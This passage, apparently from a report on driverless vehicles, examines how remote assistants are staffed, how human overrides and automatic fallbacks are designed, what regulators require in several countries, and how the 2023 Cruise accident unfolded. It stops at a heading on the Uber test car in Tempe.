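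Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about five crashes during remote driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises reporting by the electric vehicle site Electrek. In Austin, one operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. A car in Houston hit a tree stump. In August 2026, cars hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and a dumpster at about 1 mph. Tesla reported only property damage in both crashes.

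The operators take over only when a car is stuck, so any crash under remote driving is likely to follow the pattern Electrek (2026) saw in the first three crashes, in which the software got stuck and a human took over and crashed. The number of takeovers would be more informative. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but might be acceptable in 50,000, and Tesla doesn't say how many takeovers there have been.

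The crashes do show that a 10 mph limit makes collisions less severe but doesn't prevent them. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, both Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car. When two people can intervene, each may expect the other to stop the car. A specification should state which of them is in charge and require that the other can still stop the car.

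Waymo has a much narrower tool. A specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to clear a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as overseeing the fleet, which would mean about 43 cars each. Waymo denies that they watch cars at all. An assistant takes the next request from a shared pool, answers it and is then free to help another car.

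The average number of busy assistants is the number of cars, multiplied by the requests each car makes per hour and by the length of a request in hours. Waymo publishes neither the request rate nor the length, so the following values are invented. If each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the number is

3,000 × 1 × (30 / 3,600) = 25.

If each car sends two requests an hour, 50 assistants are busy full time. At three requests an hour, the company needs 75 assistants, which is more than it has on duty, and the queue grows by 600 requests every hour until the cars send fewer requests, more assistants arrive or the company takes cars off the road.

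Staff also shouldn't be busy all the time. In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, and the researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. For 70 assistants, that means no more than 49 busy at once, or slightly under two requests per car per hour. Redirecting missiles isn't much like helping taxis, so this limit is only a starting point. A company can measure the workload at which its own assistants begin to make more mistakes.

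Waymo's figures also put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides a week, so there are at most 106 seconds of assistance per ride, enough for three 30-second requests. The true figure could be far lower, so we can't tell from the staffing numbers whether the cars need a human several times a ride or once every hundred rides.

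In November 2023, weeks after a serious accident in San Francisco, the chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' competing robotaxi company, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 would keep 60 to 120 assistants busy. Waymo's cars must need help less than 4 percent of the time, since its whole staff could assist only 2.3 percent of the fleet at once. Waymo's February numbers may be out of date, because its letter reported 127 million driverless miles and Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* puts the total at more than 270 million through July 2026.

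### When every car asks at once

Average demand is a good guide to staffing if requests arrive independently. Even if 65 of 70 assistants are busy on average, a standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of only two or three seconds. But cars in the same city use the same software on the same streets, so an event that makes one car request help may make hundreds do the same.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that this is safe. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

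Suppose that in a similar power cut 600 of 3,000 cars request help within a minute, and that all 70 assistants are free. If each request takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait about four minutes for an assistant. If the scene is confusing and each request takes two minutes, they wait about 16 minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped cars block others, which may then request help getting round them.

The same event can also break the connection. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise said this happened because crowds at a music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network.

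More remote assistants don't always help. Tu.no's *«Selvkjørende» biler styres fra andre land* (2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of battery during the crowded Fourth of July celebrations in San Francisco this year, and tow trucks had to remove several of them. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) mentions at least 100 robotaxis stranded in Wuhan after a system malfunction. If a malfunction affects the company's servers, assistants may not be able to connect to the cars. A fleet's plan for peak load therefore has to include people who can go to the cars.

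Zoox has a sensible way of limiting the load on its remote assistants. It monitors how busy they are, and if they are too busy it activates more of them, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last measure works only if the company acts early, because cars already carrying passengers still have to finish their journeys. Changing the software may be better still, because a car that has information about a district-wide power cut doesn't need to request help at every dark signal.

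### Why nobody publishes the request rate

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Waymo argued that the rate would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also called the number of requests immaterial, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. May Mobility objected that its rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security and privacy. Motional did disclose that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now.

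May Mobility's point about counting is reasonable. In his original questions, Senator Edward J. Markey cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. Markey found the discrepancy unexplained. Waymo may have concealed something, or the operator and the company may have been counting different events.

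That is a good reason to agree on definitions, but not to withhold every figure. A regulator could ask for four numbers per 1,000 miles: requests the car made, requests a human answered, answers that changed what the car did, and answers the car rejected. The first would be large and the third probably much smaller, so reporting both would address Waymo's objection that the raw number misleads. Companies could protect most of their trade secrets by reporting the figures confidentially at first.

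Critics such as Markey take frequent assistance as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than companies claim. Tu.no describes today's self-driving cars as, in effect, remote-controlled taxis. The letters don't support that description for companies whose staff can't steer the cars. How often a car requests help also matters less for safety than what happens when the help is late or wrong. A car that often requests help and waits safely may be less dangerous than one that rarely does but blocks a fire station when nobody answers.

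### Rules for the people at the other end

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and announced that he was preparing a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, delays and reporting. For now, companies mostly follow voluntary guidance. In 2025, the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against a best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium had published in 2023. The audit covered training and whether staff were assisting rather than driving. It is useful evidence that Waymo follows its procedures, but little evidence that the procedures are good enough, because the industry wrote the best practice.

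California has gone further than the federal government. Its rules for testing driverless cars require companies to train their remote operators and make sure they have the right class of licence. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, so an application has to identify the version of the rules it relies on. A 2024 state law, which took effect in July 2026, requires companies to keep a telephone line open for the emergency services. If the emergency services ask a company to clear an area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area, which an inspector can check by timing the response.

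Germany's technical supervisors don't drive the vehicles they oversee. A separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, allows remote driving on public roads in approved areas.

The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the UK government in 2023 that nobody should drive a vehicle remotely from abroad, because the authorities would struggle to enforce British law there. It wanted companies to obtain permission before operating vehicles with nobody on board beyond the remote driver's line of sight. It also thought remote drivers shouldn't be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection, which would keep them from becoming a moral crumple zone. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 didn't create the licensing scheme the Commission wanted for remote driving.

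Trial guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 allow driverless taxis to operate with remote safety officers if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers, about 14 times as many staff as Waymo has on duty. The ratio is easy to check, but it does not change with how often the cars need help. It may require more officers than necessary on a quiet night and too few in a power cut, when all three of an officer's cars could stop at once.

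### Watching ships from the shore

A ship's remote operators usually have more time to react than a taxi's, so delay on the link matters less. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a ship via a geostationary satellite, and a ship at 18 knots moves 2.3 metres in that time. Giving the operators a good view is harder. A shore control centre can show radar, an electronic chart, the positions other ships broadcast, engine data and camera images, but a satellite link may not have the capacity for continuous high-quality video. The link also can't easily convey how the deck is moving or that the engine sounds wrong.

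The European research project MUNIN, which ran from 2012 to 2015, designed a shore control centre for cargo ships without crews. One operator would monitor six ships, with a captain and an engineer available for difficult cases. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had people with seafaring experience work through scenarios in a prototype. They found that operators ashore lose some of the "ship sense" that officers get from being on board. Because the study was small and used a prototype, it is better evidence of what displays need to compensate for than of how many ships one operator can safely monitor.

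Whether six ships are too many depends on how often they need attention at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each ship needs its operator for ten minutes every four hours. The operator is then busy only a quarter of the time, well below the 70 percent limit. But during the ten minutes he spends on one ship, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the other five will also need him. A company can reduce the risk by having a second operator on call, but that person also needs time to understand the situation.

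Ships on the same route can also run into the same fog or lose the same satellite link. Since the IMO's code sets no limit on ships per operator, each administration has to decide what to allow. It could ask the company to simulate two problems at once, such as a fire on one ship and a ferry crossing ahead of a second ship, and see whether the operator notices both.

Trials at sea have mostly kept a crew on board. In 2022, the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, supported by a centre ashore. According to the operators, the automated system was in use for 97.4 percent of the outward voyage and 99.7 percent of the return. This is impressive in busy waters, but people on the bridge were still in control for an average of just over a minute and a half per hour on the outward voyage. The trial doesn't show that someone ashore could have taken over at those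 times.

### What to put in the specification

The figures below are invented for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. A company would have to replace them with values it can justify from its own logs and tests.

| Item | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Delay when driving | At most 250 ms in total for the image to reach the driver and the command to reach the car; the car stops if the delay exceeds this for half a second |
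| Answers when assisting | An assistant answers 95 percent of requests within 20 seconds |
| Peak load | If 600 cars ask within one minute, an assistant answers every request within two minutes of that minute's end |
| Authority | Assistants may answer questions and suggest paths; only named, certified staff may move a car, at no more than 2 mph |
| Language | Assistants can understand passengers and police officers over a poor telephone line |
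| Licence and knowledge | A valid driving licence and a pass in a test of local road rules, repeated every six months |
| Logging | The company records the question, what the assistant saw, the answer, the delay and what the car did |
| Link failure | The car leaves the traffic lane if it can do so safely, stops and alerts a field team |

The peak load requirement is the most expensive. If nearly all 600 requests arrive at the end of the minute and each takes 30 seconds, each assistant can answer four in the two minutes allowed. The company would need 150 assistants, or software that cuts the requests to the 280 that 70 assistants can handle. An authority should ask for evidence from a rehearsal in which the company replays the logs from its worst day and sends the requests to the staff on shift.

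The log has to include what the assistant saw, because otherwise an investigator can't tell a careless answer from a reasonable answer to a blurred picture. May Mobility records its assistants' screens, but after a session ends it doesn't keep the raw data the car streamed to them. If the screen recording is too coarse to show a child at the kerb, it may not be enough to judge the assistant's answer.

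The company should test how its whole fleet responds to a lost connection, as well as how one car does. Pulling over is a good response for one car, but if 200 cars in the same district do it within a minute, they may fill every loading bay and bus stop, and some will find nowhere to go. The company should simulate a network failure across a district, count the cars that end up in a traffic lane, and work out how long its field teams would need to move them.

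## Deciding on a human override and an automatic fallback

When a driverless car loses its connection, a remote person can no longer correct it, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do on its own. This automatic response is the *fallback*. The designers also have to decide whether a person, on board or at a distance, may overrule the car while it is working normally, which is an *override*. The two decisions are linked because a dependable fallback makes an override less necessary, but somebody may need to override a fallback that is badly designed.

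### Who should be able to overrule the machine

The main reason for an override is that designers can't foresee everything. A car's software may have no response to a street collapsing into a sinkhole, but a passenger would know to stop, even without having seen one before. Emergency crews may need a car to move off a fire hose or go through a red light. A passenger may feel ill and want to get out.

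The opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) argues that regulators should make these exceptions part of the safety test. Manufacturers would have to show when the car acts alone, when it slows or stops, and when a person with legitimate authority can overrule it. Remote staff would have defined powers, which the company could quickly withdraw.

People can override a machine too late, by mistake or with bad intentions. Tesla's remote drivers in Austin took over cars that were stuck and then crashed them. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. If any stranger can signal a robotaxi to stop, someone could use that signal to trap its passenger.

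An operator can also have an override without having real control. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe "rubber stamping", in which an operator approves the machine's decisions without the time or expertise to assess them. They compare it to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Automation bias can undermine even an expert's judgement.

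A simple inequality helps to compare the benefit and the harm. Let *m* be the share of situations in which the machine makes a mistake, *c* the share of those mistakes that the person corrects in time, and *w* the share of all other situations in which the person wrongly overrides it. If an uncorrected mistake does harm *H* and a wrong override does harm *W*, the override is worth having when

m × c × H > (1 − m) × w × W.

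Suppose the machine makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 situations, the person corrects half of these mistakes, and the person wrongly overrides the machine in one of every 1,000 situations. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the override causes 20 times as much harm as it prevents. If a wrong override does only a hundredth of the harm, because it only stops the car briefly on a quiet street, the override prevents five times as much harm as it causes.

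The answer can therefore differ between commands to the same car. A passenger can reasonably have a button to request a stop, but shouldn't have one that releases the brakes when the car stops for a pedestrian. Aircraft makers also disagree about how far pilots should be able to override the computers. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner's computers don't let the pilot stall it, whereas the pilot of a Boeing 777 can exceed the computer's limits by pulling harder.

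### How often robotaxis crash

If a machine rarely makes mistakes, *m* is small and an override has less to correct. The best recent evidence on robotaxis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars drove about 50 million miles and people about 222 billion, according to the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

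Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

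The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The researchers also had to judge from each crash description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They could have made mistakes, but they would have had to miss about 139 of Waymo's crashes to erase the difference. The human crash rate is probably too low, since people don't report about half of their crashes, and that would make the reduction look smaller than it is.

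The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline suggests. Its crash data end in December 2024, and only Waymo supplied the mileage needed to calculate a rate, so the results don't apply to other companies. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so 50 million miles are too few to compare deaths. The benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so it is easier to beat than the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver.

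Waymo's own figures cover more driving. The company claims 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, though some safety advocates consider its data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

None of this shows whether a robotaxi should have an override, because the study compared human drivers with a whole service, which includes remote assistants and managers who keep cars off the road in bad weather. Testing whether a stop button helps would require comparing similar cars with and without one.

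A low crash rate also does not establish meaningful human control. Two fleets could crash equally rarely even if only one has a safety manager who knows the software's weaknesses. Crash statistics also leave out incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching it. Meaningful human control does not guarantee a low crash rate, either. Most of the people in the benchmark had their hands on the wheel and knew they were responsible, yet they crashed about three times as often per mile.

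### What the machine needs when nobody acts

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup and can, for example, press the brake pedal harder if the brake booster fails. A car without a driver needs a second way to brake and steer, a second power supply, and a second computer that can bring it to a safe place if the main one fails. Engineers call such a system *fail-operational* because it keeps working after a fault, whereas a *fail-safe* system shuts down into a harmless state.

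Duplicating a system helps only if one fault can't disable both copies. Suppose each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail within the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 disables both, perhaps because they share a connector that lets in water, the car loses all braking about once in 10 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would drive 10 million hours in 11 months.

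The backup also has to last until the fallback manoeuvre is complete. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 130 km/h stops in 9 seconds. If the car has to reach an exit 5 kilometres away at 80 km/h, its backup sensing, steering and power have to work for nearly four minutes.

An automatic fallback is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that SAE's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name. A specification should therefore name the acceptable stopping places and define what the vehicle does if it can't reach one.

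### Where stopping is safe

A metro train can usually stop safely because the signalling keeps the next train away. The main exception is a fire in a tunnel, when the train should normally continue to a station if it can. In Baku in 1995, a burning metro train stopped between stations, and nearly 300 people died.

On a motorway, the traffic behind makes stopping dangerous. Suppose an automated car stops in its lane and a driver approaching at 130 km/h sees it from 150 metres away. That driver needs about 100 metres to brake, which leaves 50 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to realise that the car isn't moving and react. The automated car should use the hard shoulder or an exit if it can, and stop in the lane only if continuing would be worse.

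A ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current. At 2 knots, it drifts a kilometre in 16 minutes, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. The automatic shutdown on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* protected the engines but endangered the ship. The right fallback therefore depends on where the ship is. In open water, it might use its engines to hold its position, while in a narrow channel it may be safer to continue slowly.

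An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Garmin's Autoland, which American authorities first certified in 2020, chooses an airport and lands a small aircraft if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button. It combines override and fallback unusually well, because the passenger only has to decide whether the pilot can still fly.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco added to a pedestrian's injuries by carrying out its automatic fallback. Cruise (2024) released two investigations in one document. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes.

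The robotaxi, with nobody on board, crossed a junction alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had stepped onto the far crosswalk against a red signal, walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below come from Exponent's analysis, some of them through Koopman's reconstruction.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
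|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
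| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

Exponent attributed the second movement to the software misclassifying the impact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from treating the spot as a place to stop.

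Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman, citing a later page of the same analysis, argues that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. To stop from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet, it would have had to brake at about 5.2 metres per second squared, or 7.5 if the brakes took a quarter of a second to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's claim is plausible.

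The dragging was much easier to prevent. The remote assistants connected about three seconds after the first stop, and a camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout. But the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so the assistants would have had to notice her and halt a manoeuvre already in progress. If the car had needed their approval to move, the same assistants, using the same cameras, would probably have kept it still.

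Koopman recommends that a car which has hit something wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of public anger about earlier cars that had blocked traffic, but he gives no direct evidence. Waiting after a collision would cause little disruption overall, because collisions are rare. The rule would need exceptions, for example if the car has stopped on a level crossing.

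The accident also shows a weakness in Tsipursky's proposal, which relies on the car detecting that it is outside its limits. Cruise's software had assigned the collision to a known category and followed the rule for it, so a rule based on the car's own confidence might not have stopped the car. A rule that applied after every collision would have stopped it regardless of the category.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to show officials a video without describing the dragging, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The company's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also omitted it, according to the agency's later consent order. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise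 recalled 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. That finding calls for some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in a commentary (Smith (2024)) that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss General Motors' own. The report's account of the technical sequence is more reliable, because it relies on recorded data and the consent order confirms the dragging.

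### When a robotaxi meets a fire engine

Emergency crews reached the woman about eight minutes after the collision. They used the car's communication link to ask the remote assistants to keep the car still while they freed her. Crews elsewhere have had more trouble getting robotaxis to do what they need.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the vehicle can't do what the situation requires, even if none of its parts is broken.

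The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest American fleet. But a larger fleet will have more incidents even if each car behaves no worse, so regulators should count incidents per encounter with an emergency crew.

Texas introduced its own requirements in 2026. Since 28 May, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, as Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) explains. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company must give the Department of Public Safety a plan that tells emergency crews how to:

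- contact a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating;
- remove the vehicle from the road and tow it safely;
- recognise whether the automated driving system is on.

By late February, the department had listed 18 such plans on its page Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

This gives crews someone to call, but not necessarily an override. The law doesn't require a control that a firefighter can use, and it sets no deadline for the specialist to answer, unlike California, which has a two-minute rule for clearing an area. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as "stable and stopped", but only after its automated driving system fails. That requirement doesn't cover a car that drives into a fire scene with all its systems working.

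Enforcement is also weak. A company states in writing that its vehicles meet the requirements, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must approve any complete application. According to Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department may act against a company only if its vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, and even then it must first allow a reasonable period for corrections. But it can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents. The department may therefore find it harder to stop a car that repeatedly blocks a fire station than one whose company has outdated documents, although police can still enforce traffic law.

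### The limits of control at sea

Emergency crews can walk up to a car on a street, but some machines at sea are out of human reach for hours. Albrecht and colleagues argue that meaningful human control isn't viable for some of these machines, and that this is partly a matter of principle.

On one account, meaningful human control closes responsibility gaps by requiring an operator to be significantly involved in the machine's individual decisions and to have the expertise to judge them. Monitoring can be enough where the moral stakes are lower. Deciding only when and how to use the machine is never enough, because its later decisions are then outside human control.

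Human override is very difficult in practice underwater because water absorbs radio waves, cables have limited range, and sound is slow. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message to a vehicle 6 kilometres away and its reply take about 8 seconds in total. Surface ships have better links, but a remote master still can't intervene when the connection is down.

Their objection in principle would apply even with a perfect connection. People use highly autonomous machines because the machines can work faster than humans or in places too dangerous for them. Having an operator assess every important decision removes much of that advantage, but an operator who approves decisions quickly to keep up no longer has meaningful control. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that highly autonomous machines are unjustified where responsibility is essential, as with weapons. Where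 the moral stakes are lower and the machine is demonstrably safe, other forms of governance can replace meaningful human control.

Calvert would reject the first step, because he counts designers and regulators among the people who can exert meaningful human control. He also reports a proposal from the weapons debate called "boxed autonomy", in which a person sets the machine's limits beforehand. An underwater vehicle that inspects harbour walls could have a fixed area, a maximum speed and a rule to keep 50 metres away from anything that might be a diver. If tests show that it stays within these limits, and the manager who sends it out knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility, it can meet both Delft conditions without any connection.

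This reply answers the claim that control always requires an operator close to each decision. It deals less well with another of Albrecht and colleagues' points, that people value autonomous machines partly because they find their own solutions to unexpected problems. If the harbour vehicle can invent a new way round an obstacle, the manager may not know what she is accepting responsibility for. Better limits would help but would also make the vehicle less autonomous. So the distance between human and machine matters less than how far the machine's behaviour can depart from what anyone understood beforehand.

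The dispute also affects who can be blamed for an accident. If nobody controls the harbour vehicle once it dives, its owner can more easily argue that nobody is to blame when it hits a diver. The Delft account makes that excuse harder to use, but only if somebody checks the manager's understanding before the dive.

### Whether such distant control deserves the name

A regulator who approved a car two years ago and hasn't heard about it since has authorised it but hardly controls it. She has a better claim to control if she receives reports of the car's failures, understands them and can restrict its use before many more people are at risk.

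A safety manager's speed matters too, although over days or weeks rather than the seconds in which a driver must react. Suppose a software update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once in 100,000 rides. At Waymo's 400,000 rides a week, about four dangerous events would occur if the manager took a week to detect and correct the error, and about 17 if it took a month. A specification can limit this delay and require a test with a simulated fault report.

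Distant control can prevent the first accident of a given kind only if somebody foresaw it, however fast the reporting is. It is therefore reasonable to call this control "meaningful human control" for situations that designers foresaw and tested, and for repeated failures that they can correct in time. When something new happens and nobody can intervene, the people who sent the machine out may still be responsible for doing so, but they don't control what it does.

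### Choosing an arrangement

The table gives a starting point for some common cases. An override is most useful when the person has time to use it and can judge the situation well, and when a mistake does little harm.

| Situation | Time available | Quality of human judgement | Harm if the override is wrong | Recommended arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car brakes for a pedestrian | Under 2 seconds | Poor; the passenger may not have seen the pedestrian | Severe | No passenger override |
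| A passenger wants to get out | Seconds to minutes | Good about their own needs, poorer about traffic | Low on a quiet street, severe on a motorway | A stop request; the car chooses the nearest safe place |
| A robotaxi has hit something | Usually minutes | Good if cameras show the area around and under the car | Low if it stays still, severe if it moves | The car stays still until a named person approves movement, with listed exceptions |
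| A firefighter or police officer directs a robotaxi | Seconds to minutes | Good; they can see the whole scene | Moderate, but severe if an impostor gives the order | Obey signals to stop; confirm who is giving an order to move |
| A level 3 car develops a fault on a motorway | Often 10 seconds or more | Varies with the driver's attention | Severe | A takeover request, with a backup that can reach the shoulder or an exit |
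| A driverless metro train stops in a tunnel | Minutes, less in a fire | Good, if the control centre has working cameras and alarms | Severe if people are on the track | Only the control centre may restart it; in a fire, it continues to a station if it can |
| A remotely supervised ship approaches traffic | Minutes | Good if the master knows the ship and the situation | Severe | The master can override; if the link fails, the fallback depends on the ship's location |
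| An underwater vehicle is out of contact | None | Available only before the dive | Not applicable | Tested limits on area and behaviour, automatic return, and a named person who answers for the mission |

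## Establishing after an accident who was in control

A specification may name someone who can stop the vehicle, and that person may have passed every test of their ability to do it. After an accident, an investigator can check whether they could actually have prevented the harm, and who else could have. Courts instead decide who has to pay or deserves punishment, and this is sometimes a person who had very little control.

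### The order of an investigation

Johnsen and Park base their method on those of the official accident investigators in Norway and Australia:

1. Put the events and everyone involved on a timeline.
2. Establish what each person could perceive, understand and foresee at each point.
3. Examine local conditions, such as fatigue, noise and workload, and the barriers that should have prevented the accident or limited the harm.
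4. Examine the design of the system, from the first definition of the project to the tests with users.
5. Examine the organisation and the regulation behind it.

The order matters because an investigator who begins with the last person to touch the controls may never look beyond that person. Johnsen and Park draw the timeline as a diagram with a row for each actor and time running across the page. A diagram of the Cruise accident would show the remote assistants connecting only after the car had started to move again.

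In the second step, the investigator has to reconstruct what was on the displays at the time. Someone who already knows how the accident ended will find the important alarm obvious, but the crew may have seen it among 30 others. Johnsen and Park treat poor situation awareness as a sign of poor design and too little time, rather than human failure. That is a good default, but it doesn't fit a driver who was looking for a phone on the floor.

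For the later steps, they reuse the questions about task analysis and user testing from their definition of control, and also ask whether people did the work as its planners imagined. These questions help explain why people acted as they did, but don't directly establish who had control. An investigator can also ask whether each person on the timeline had enough time, counting from when they could first have noticed the danger, and whether a comparable person with the same training and displays would have done better. To cover tracing, the investigator can ask whether each person knew that the task was theirs.

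Johnsen and Park also want investigators to avoid assigning blame, so that people report mistakes openly. European aviation law calls this "just culture", which doesn't tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Somebody therefore has to judge how badly a person behaved, preferably after the investigators have finished the five steps.

### What the vehicle has to record

| Data | What it helps to establish |
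|---|---|
| The state of each function, including whether it could still brake or steer | Whether the vehicle or the person was supposed to act |
| The reason a function switched off | Whether the person could have expected it |
| What the software detected, how it classified it and what it planned | Whether the vehicle had information that the person lacked |
| The time and form of each alert | Whether the person could have noticed it |
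| The person's gaze, hands, steering and pedal use | When they noticed the danger and how they responded |
| Warnings and lockouts on earlier journeys | Whether the company knew about a pattern of misuse |
| Versions of the software and maps, and who released them | Whose decisions shaped the behaviour |
| Images, messages and delays on any remote link | What remote staff could see |

The first item can be hard to establish. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas, killing a woman, had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. In the Benavides case, the driver also pressed the accelerator, but less far, and Autopilot kept steering. Years later, the two sides' lawyers still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes.

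Besides a crash recorder, a vehicle needs a log of mode changes, alerts and lockouts that covers whole journeys, because data from the last few seconds isn't enough. American crash recorders have typically saved about five seconds of data before an impact, and a 2024 federal rule extends this to 20 seconds for newer cars. But in the Benavides case, Autopilot gave its last warning about its brakes 66 seconds before the crash, and the driver's history of misuse went back three months.

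Someone other than the manufacturer should hold a copy of the crash data. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) recounts suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted such data. A specification could require the vehicle to send a sealed copy to an independent body after any serious collision, and strictly limit who may watch video of the people inside.

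### The Uber test car in Tempe

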